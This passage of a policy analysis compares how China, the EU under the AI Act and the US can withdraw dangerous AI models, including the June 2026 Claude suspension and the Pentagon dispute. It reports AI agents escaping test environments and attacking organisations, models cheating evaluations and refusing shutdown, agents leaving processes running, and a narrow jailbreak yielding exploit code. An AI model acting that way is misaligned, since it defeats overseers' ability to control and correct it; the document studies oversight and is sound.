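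Article 21 of the 2021 regulations is the closest thing in these rules to discontinuance approval. An operator that merges, splits up or dissolves must report it and deal with the infrastructure as its regulator requires. The article applies to changes in the operator itself, so it probably would not stop a cloud company from retiring one model. The Cybersecurity Law puts a similar but lighter duty on everyone who sells network products or services, critical or not. They may not end security maintenance before the agreed or prescribed date. They must also fix security defects immediately, and it is unclear which duty takes priority if the only fix is to switch the product off.

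Designation helps withdrawal most directly through purchasing rules. Network products and services that CII operators buy must pass a government security review if they may affect national security. The best-known case is Micron, an American memory chip maker. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it said the products had failed and told CII operators to stop buying them. Under Article 67, operators that use a product that has failed a review or skipped a required one must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

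A Chinese regulator could in principle remove an AI model from every power company and bank this way. It would not need to show that each bank had mismanaged a risk, which DORA's Article 42 requires. But the Micron review took seven weeks, and the rules allow 30 working days for an ordinary review, 45 for a complicated one, and at least 90 more if the agencies involved disagree. Reviewers must also consider how a supply cutoff would affect CII, which counts against a foreign supplier whose government might order it to stop supplying.

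The 2026 amendments raised the penalties but, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), left operators' duties unchanged. If an operator's breach of its security duties causes CII to lose its main functions, the fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), ten times the old maximum. The manager responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. An operator that carefully switched off a dangerous AI system would not be in breach, so it should not be fined, but a nervous manager might still wait for an official order before shutting down something the grid depends on.

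### How the state assesses cloud services

Cloud platforms that serve government bodies and CII operators go through a separate assessment under measures the CAC and three other agencies issued in 2019. The provider applies, and the assessors examine its finances, the background of staff who can access customers' data, its supply chain, its security and its ability to keep running. They also examine how feasible and convenient it is for customers to move their data elsewhere. A pass is valid for three years, and the CAC publishes the result.

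The Chinese authorities therefore consider substitutability before a platform wins its most sensitive customers, while the EU's Lead Overseer assesses it only after a provider has become critical. It is hard to say how strictly the Chinese assessors apply the criterion, because they publish which platforms passed but not how well each did. Because the assessment covers the platform, a government office that runs a new model on an approved cloud gets little assurance about the model.

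### Separate rules for AI services

Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the 2021 regulations list AI models as a type of CII. A regulator could treat a very large chatbot as an information service and identify it as CII, and may already have done so, since there is no public list of CII. The ordinary rules for AI services apply whether or not a service is identified as CII.

China's main rules on generative AI are the interim measures of August 2023, which cover services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes the names of registered services. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct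 a violation or the case is serious. The measures also require providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service, which gives Chinese AI companies a general duty of continuity that their American and European rivals lack. They include no procedure for getting permission to stop.

They do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally, so sector regulators oversee uses such as a bank's fraud screening or a hospital's diagnostic tool. In June 2026, for example, the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

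Policy on AI agents goes further towards emergency withdrawal. In a May 2026 policy document, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document sets no penalties, but it may influence how courts and regulators judge whether a company took enough care. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, warns that a company that cannot disable a compromised plug-in or model in an emergency may be found to have neglected its security duties. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

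### Powers to stop a service

The Cybersecurity Law alone gives the authorities five ways to interrupt a service, and only one of them depends on CII status.

| Power | What it can stop | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summoning a company's head and demanding changes (Article 58) | Whatever the authority asks the company to change | A fairly serious security risk, or an incident |
| Order to stop transmitting banned information (Article 52) | Particular content | The law prohibits the information |
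| Suspending the business, closing a website or app, or revoking a licence (Article 69) | The whole service | The company failed to stop banned information, and refuses to correct this or the case is serious |
| Order to stop using a product (Article 67) | A product used by a CII operator | It failed a security review or skipped a required one |
| Restricting network communications in an area (Article 60) | Everything online there | The State Council decides or approves it, for national security or public order |

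These powers are broad enough to cover both the hacking model and the weapons model from the earlier examples. Article 29 forbids anyone to give technical support to people they know are endangering cybersecurity, so a data centre owner who knowingly keeps hosting the hacking model is breaking the law and the police can step in. The weapons model is the harder case elsewhere but probably the easier one in China, because Chinese law regulates what a service tells its users. Instructions for making a banned weapon are prohibited information, the 2023 measures hold the provider responsible for what its model produces, and a provider that won't stop can lose its whole service.

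The power that makes this possible is a power to censor. Chinese law also prohibits incitement to subvert the state and information that harms national unity or the nation's reputation. An official could use the same article against a model that helps terrorists and one that answers questions about Tiananmen Square, and in either case users would see only that the service was gone.

Regulators can also restrict a service through app stores. On 4 July 2021, two days after announcing a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, the CAC ordered stores to remove Didi's app. People who had already installed it could still book rides. The app returned to stores in January 2023, after Didi had paid a fine of 8 billion yuan. In the EU AI Act's terms, the order was closer to a withdrawal than a recall. If a dangerous model runs on the provider's servers, removing its app would achieve little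 unless the provider also shut the model down.

The authorities also do this at scale. Mehr News' *پاکسازی اکوسیستم هوش مصنوعی در چین/ برخورد با ۱۴ هزار محصول متخلف*, an Iranian report based on official figures, describes the first phase of a campaign that the CAC began in April 2026. Regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents, and 1,300 products were removed from online marketplaces. The campaign focused on unregistered models, unlabelled AI content, weak filtering and poisoned training data. Most of the products were presumably small, so the figures show that regulators can find and remove many offenders but are weak evidence of how they would treat a single model used by half the country.

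Article 60 is the least targeted of the five powers. Before the law existed, the government cut off most of the internet in Xinjiang for about ten months after the July 2009 riots. Cutting off a region to stop an AI model would also disconnect its hospitals and payment systems, and a model hosted elsewhere would keep running for users outside the region.

### AI in emergency plans and safety frameworks

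The national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks to prepare for, alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Law requires the CAC and sector regulators to have plans that grade incidents by severity and set a response for each grade. None of these texts publicly specifies who would switch off a widely used model, or in what order.

The most detailed official thinking is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, already mentioned a future AI that might copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, lists "preventing loss of control"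 among its principles and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may change too fast for humans to control.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that the new version discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down. It recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and have a person approve risky actions. When they retire an agent, they should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it left running. That last step is easy to forget in an emergency, but an agent that has started programs on other machines may keep acting through them after its model is withdrawn.

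The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Officials can summon a company's head and demand changes, so the framework may have more force than its legal status suggests.

### The end of custom companions in July 2026

In April 2026 the CAC issued rules on humanlike AI services, which imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July. Providers must warn people who overuse these services and step in when someone shows signs of addiction. They may not encourage emotional dependence that damages real relationships, or train models on sensitive conversations. Customer service bots and workplace assistants are exempt.

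Three of the largest chatbots dropped the feature that let users design their own characters, such as a virtual boyfriend or a copy of a pop star:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The CAC issues the rules |
| June | Tencent removes the feature from its chatbot Yuanbao |
| 5 July | The press reports that ByteDance and Alibaba will follow |
| 10 July | Alibaba's Qwen disables humanlike and user-created agents |
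| 15 July | The rules take effect; Doubao's feature ends, as do Qwen's remaining agent functions |
| 15 October | ByteDance's deadline for deleting Doubao users' agent data |

Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, though only some of them would have used custom characters. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) mentions protests by Tencent's users, who lost their chat histories. ByteDance gave its users three months to export theirs. None of the Chinese companies appears to have reversed its decision, unlike OpenAI, which temporarily did so with GPT-4o.

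The rules regulate companion services but do not ban them. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that ByteDance directed users to a separate companion app. The company attributed the change to "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites an analyst who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a service that earned little, so they may already have had a reason to withdraw it.

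Under the definition used here, the providers withdrew one function, partly because a regulator considered it harmful. This was hardly an emergency, since the companies had about three months between the publication of the rules and the deadline, and the models behind the characters kept running. Still, three fierce competitors removed the same popular feature within weeks of each other, without any known order to do so and without anyone having to designate them as critical first.

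### Is withdrawal easier in China?

The argument that emergency withdrawal is easier in China rests mostly on regulators' power to act without waiting for a list, a recommendation or a provider's reply. They know from registration which public AI services exist, and their powers cover harmful output as well as network failures. Companies also have a strong incentive to obey early. Didi publicly accepted its fine, and large Chinese platforms very rarely take the CAC to court. The argument seems right for public chatbots, which a Chinese regulator could probably take offline within hours.

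It is weaker for models that organisations have built into their work, and the government wants as many of those as possible. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT, describes as spreading AI throughout society. The policy aims for intelligent devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026), the state security minister said that AI products in China had passed 500 million users by June 2026. Concordia AI, a safety research group, warned in July that agents were carrying AI into the software of banks, hospitals and factories, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). A local official who has spent two years meeting adoption targets will be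 reluctant to report that the city's hospitals should stop using a model. The more the government's own offices use a model, the more likely the government is to tell the provider to keep it running.

CII operators must give priority to "secure and reliable" products, which in practice favours Chinese ones, and the leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China. If a fault affected several Chinese models at once, operators would have no foreign alternative. But China has many capable developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, so replacing a single model may be no harder than in Europe. Replacing a cloud or its chips would be much harder because of American export controls. Framework 3.0 lists a supply chain cut by foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, so Chinese officials already think of withdrawal as something other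 governments might do to them.

The most serious limit on state control is that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The CAC can make Moonshot take down its own service, but thousands of organisations, some of them abroad, may be running copies of the model on their own machines. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that other open-source exports could get automatic licences. The controls might slow the spread of future models, but they would not recall copies already downloaded. Inside China, regulators could order organisations to delete their copies, but they would first have to find them, and the registration of public services does little to help them find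 a model that a factory downloaded for its own use.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Nobody outside the government knows which AI or cloud services are CII, and the 2021 regulations forbid anyone to probe CII for weaknesses without permission, which rules out most independent testing. When a service disappears, the only explanation may be a phrase like "product adjustment". No order telling Chinese banks or hospitals to stop using a major domestic model seems to have become public. Regulators may not have needed to issue one, may have been afraid to, or may have given the instruction informally, for example by phone.

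## Withdrawal on grounds of danger, under the EU AI Act and in the June 2026 Claude suspension

Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot for what it tells users, whether or not the chatbot counts as critical infrastructure. The European Commission has had a comparable power over the most capable AI models since August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. The US has no such law, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force two Claude models offline within hours. Officials use these powers because they believe a model is dangerous, and their authority doesn't depend on how many people need the model.

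### Naming a model as risky

The AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model (broadly, a foundation model) and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". Broadly, this is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously harm the public or the EU market, and could spread through everything built on the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that the Commission expects these providers to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model.

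Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 23 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This matters for small models trained on a larger model's answers, since they can be very capable for the computing power used to train them.

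The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The following table compares this with designation under DORA.

| | Critical provider under DORA | Model with systemic risk under the AI Act |
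|---|---|---|
| What the authority names | A company | A model |
| Main concern | The harm if the service stops | The harm the model could do while it works |
| Main test | Customers' dependence and difficulty in switching | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who decides | The three EU financial supervisors | The Commission, unless the presumption applies |
| Who must obey an order to stop | The provider's financial customers | The model's provider |

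A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts, so a model can enter the AI Act's category before anyone depends on it. This timing is much better for emergency withdrawal than DORA's, which puts a supplier in its category only after others depend on it, because the Commission can learn about the model and its developer while removing the model would still cause little disruption.

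The AI Act does take some account of dependence, though. When the Commission itself designates a model, it must consider the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Wide use counts as a risk because a flaw in a popular model affects more people. Wide use also makes a model harder to withdraw, but the criteria don't cover that.

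The Act also has a separate category of high-risk AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into a civilian or a military plane. Article 79 lets national authorities order an operator to withdraw a dangerous AI system within at most 15 working days. The Commission can stop the supply of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

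### The power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the mild wording, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't meet the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would normally start by asking the provider for documents under Article 91. If the response is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. Before requesting a measure, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

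The Commission could probably skip most of these steps in an emergency, since the dialogue is optional. Article 93 requires a prior evaluation, with "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, only when the Commission wants the provider to reduce the risk. On a literal reading, the Commission can ask for withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate, without having evaluated the model. It would be odd for withdrawal to need less evidence than a milder measure, and a court would probably still expect solid evidence because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

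Article 94 gives the provider some protection by applying the procedural rules of a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand, unless the measure is too urgent for health, safety or other public-interest reasons. In urgent cases it acts first, then hears the provider as soon as possible and promptly reviews the decision. The provider can also challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

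If the Commission learned of a dangerous model on Monday 1 March 2027 and proposed a withdrawal that day, the ten working days would end on 15 March, and it could request the withdrawal on 16 March. In an urgent case, it could request the withdrawal on 1 March. Suspending banks' use of a provider under DORA would take at least 90 days from the same starting date.

The power also covers more kinds of danger. The hacking model and the weapons model from the earlier examples both create risks that the AI Act names, assuming they are advanced enough to qualify. The weapons model fell outside most of the Australian, British and American powers because it didn't attack anyone's infrastructure, but the AI Act doesn't require such an attack.

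Article 93 also has gaps. The Commission can't switch a model off itself, so a provider that ignored its request could leave the model running while the two sides argued over a fine. The request binds the model's provider, so Anthropic would have to get Amazon to stop serving a Claude model that Amazon runs on Bedrock. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, but Article 93 applies the words to models without explaining what recalling a model would involve, for example when its weights are public. The Commission can also restrict a model only in the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could keep using it against European targets.

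Article 93 does not require the Commission to consider who would lose the model. Under DORA, by contrast, an authority must weigh the danger to a bank's business and give the bank time to leave its provider. The Commission could order a withdrawal without any transition period. An emergency may require that, but hospitals using the model would then depend entirely on whatever fallback they had planned.

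### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 yet. Its first step was to send companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies received requests because they hadn't published summaries of their training data.

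The Commission's tone hardened after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

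On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This lack of information is a bigger obstacle to emergency withdrawal than the wording of Article 93, because even if officials could use the power within a day, they might learn of the danger a month late.

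Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said at the time that the Commission had only sent requests for information.

The incidents also show a gap in the law. They happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts models that a developer uses only for research before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, which the Commission could fine. But it can't withdraw a model that isn't yet on the market, so Article 93 does little about a dangerous model that a company runs only on its own premises.

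Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. After four months the Commission had sent letters. That isn't unreasonable, because an escape during a test is a weak basis for recalling a released product. Acting also carries a high political risk. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

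### The order of 12 June

The US government withdrew two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in one evening, two months before the Commission's powers began. Anthropic had released them on Tuesday 9 June, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

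| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the government's directive and disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets "trusted partners" have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services |

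A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the directive came from the Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology within the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

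If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept both models, and American hackers could have gone on using one that the government considered unsafe in foreign hands. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider nationality-based controls. If developers build them, a similar order in future may cut off only foreign users. That might suit a government worried about foreign spies, but it would do little about a model that was dangerous whoever used it.

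Anthropic obeyed the order within hours even though it disagreed. It had little choice, since wilfully breaking US export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The government therefore needed a legal order.

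### The evidence and the process

The government only outlined its reasons. It feared that someone could "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards), and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the government was worried about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

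The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said officials had verbally described one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

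The suspension traced back to researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and also builds competing models. They had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested this, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

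Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. But Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the order was probably a false alarm. Officials couldn't have known this on 12 June, and any power that works within hours will sometimes be used on evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

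Anthropic's objection to the process is stronger than its objection to the evidence. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A company that doesn't know exactly what officials think is wrong can neither fix the fault nor show that it doesn't exist. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have had to state its grounds in writing, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests on other models. In an urgent case, the hearing would have come promptly after the shutdown. American export law exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review.

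Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The warning has merit. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to shut a model down, officials could justify withdrawing any model, and the decision would depend on which company they distrusted most. But requiring officials to wait for a jailbreak that unlocks everything would let real harm happen first. A published severity scale would help with both problems.

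### What Anthropic changed

On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced changes to its safeguards and to its dealings with the government. It had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the episode still affects customers.

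Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily people could find them. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

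These changes could make a second emergency easier to handle, since officials would know the models better and have a shared way of describing the problem. The promises are voluntary, though, and fall short of the legal process Anthropic had asked for. The scale also seems designed mainly for jailbreaks, so it would be less useful if the danger came from the model's own behaviour.

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI was also affected, limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Holding back a model is much easier than withdrawing one, because customers do not yet depend on it.

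### Who lost access and who got it back first

Nobody seems to have published figures on customers' losses from the suspension. Greenberg Traurig warned of interrupted services at companies that had connected Fable 5 to their own software, especially where a tool switched automatically to the newest model. It also told them to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model through another platform. The lack of figures may mean the disruption was mild, but companies rarely publicise such losses.

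Anthropic kept all its other models running, so customers could move to Opus 4.8. That model had in effect been a substitute since Fable 5's launch, because it received some of the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Greenberg Traurig still advised companies to check their own validation rules and promises to customers before switching.

The withdrawal also affected the cloud platforms. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as quickly as possible. Amazon can set its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, but that control evidently didn't keep Fable 5 available there.

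The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, and Anthropic had first shared an earlier version in April. Firms still using that earlier version presumably kept it, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, but neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have confirmed this. If the firms kept it, the government let known users keep a model with hacking skills similar to Fable 5's and fewer safeguards.

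On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". More than 100 companies and institutions were due to get access, according to a source quoted by Fatimah. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable to everyone else until 1 July. This order makes sense if the main fear was misuse by outsiders, because a power company using Mythos 5 to find holes in its own software is much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous customer.

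The government didn't reveal how it chose the organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't object to safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Foreign infrastructure operators also had to wait longer than American ones with the same weaknesses, because Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for international partners when the controls ended on 30 June.

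Critical status therefore did affect the withdrawal, but it was the status of the customers that counted, not Anthropic's.

### The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude

Another dispute between Anthropic and the US government, over which Anthropic sued, shows how long it can take to remove an AI model that an organisation has built into its work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025.

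In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger by designating it a supply chain risk, or perhaps treat it as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

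Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk and that national security urgently required action. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

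The deadline fits poorly with the finding of urgency. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The 180 days ended around the start of September. Late that month, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the Pentagon as free to "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests the removal wasn't finished. It is unclear whether the Pentagon exempted any systems from the deadline.

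Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won in California on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The judge also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

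In Washington, D.C., Anthropic lost its challenge to the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now the designation remains in force for Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

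The Washington ruling could discourage developers from keeping control over their models. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this, whatever its motives, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials might now use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. A developer that could remotely switch off a model that had become dangerous would be at least as exposed, since it could cut off the customer's access.

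Anthropic can't withdraw Claude Gov once the government has deployed it on a national security system. The California court found it undisputed that the company has no backdoor into the deployed model and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses it. If the model turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could warn the Pentagon and stop sending updates, but only the Pentagon could switch it off.

### How far the speed of June carries over

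The government got Fable 5 switched off in an evening but gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from the Pentagon. Its reasons explain part of the difference. In June, officials said a jailbreak might already be putting national security at risk, whereas the Pentagon objected to what Anthropic might do to its models later. If the California judge is right, Pentagon officials didn't really believe Claude was dangerous, so they had no reason to hurry. The 180-day timetable is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the Pentagon could remove a model it did consider dangerous.

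How deeply customers had built the models into their work probably explains much of the rest. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers can have adapted their systems to it or retired their previous models, and most could go back to those. The Pentagon had used Claude in various forms for about two years, and contractors had built it into their own products. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the delay wasn't due to an uncooperative provider.

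The June suspension also had features that another case might lack. Both models ran on servers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled, and nobody had published the weights. Anthropic was an American company, faced criminal penalties, and obeyed the order while disputing it. The same order would have achieved much less against a Chinese developer or a model that thousands of companies had downloaded.

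The case shows that a government and a developer can take a frontier model away from customers worldwide on a Friday evening and restore it when the concern has passed. This is useful evidence, particularly for the first days after a release, when outside testers are most likely to find faults that the developer missed. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has been in use for two years. By then, operators of critical infrastructure would probably ask for an exemption before the shutdown, and a government that gave them priority in June would find it hard to refuse. If the danger came from the model itself, the exemption would leave it running in the places where it could do the most damage.

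## Whether designation marks a provider as too important to remove

When the US government began to relax its June 2026 order against Anthropic, operators of critical infrastructure regained access to a model before almost anyone else. Officials made that exception for the sake of the customers. A government that had already designated the developer itself as critical might hesitate to switch off its models at all, even if no law prevented it. That hesitation would come from the indispensability signal, which is what markets, customers and officials infer from a designation about whether the state would ever let the provider stop or fail.

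### How a label could make a provider harder to stop

The case that designation hinders emergency withdrawal rests on five premises:

1. An authority that designates a provider certifies that the provider's failure would be disastrous.
2. Customers and investors infer that the state will not let the service stop.
3. The provider now looks like the safest choice, so more customers join it and fewer pay for a backup.
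4. The officials who made the designation become answerable for keeping the service running.
5. An order to stop therefore harms more people than it would have before, and brings more blame on whoever gives it.

If all five hold, officials will wait for stronger evidence of danger before they act. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running would cause €10 billion of harm, and that switching it off would cost its customers €1 billion whether or not it was dangerous. An official who weighs only these two costs should switch it off once the chance of danger passes 10%. If designation draws in so many customers that the shutdown costs €3 billion, the threshold rises to 30%. Waiting for stronger evidence is then reasonable, because the shutdown costs more. Fear of blame would raise the threshold further, because people would notice the payments that fail after a shutdown but not the attack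 it prevented.

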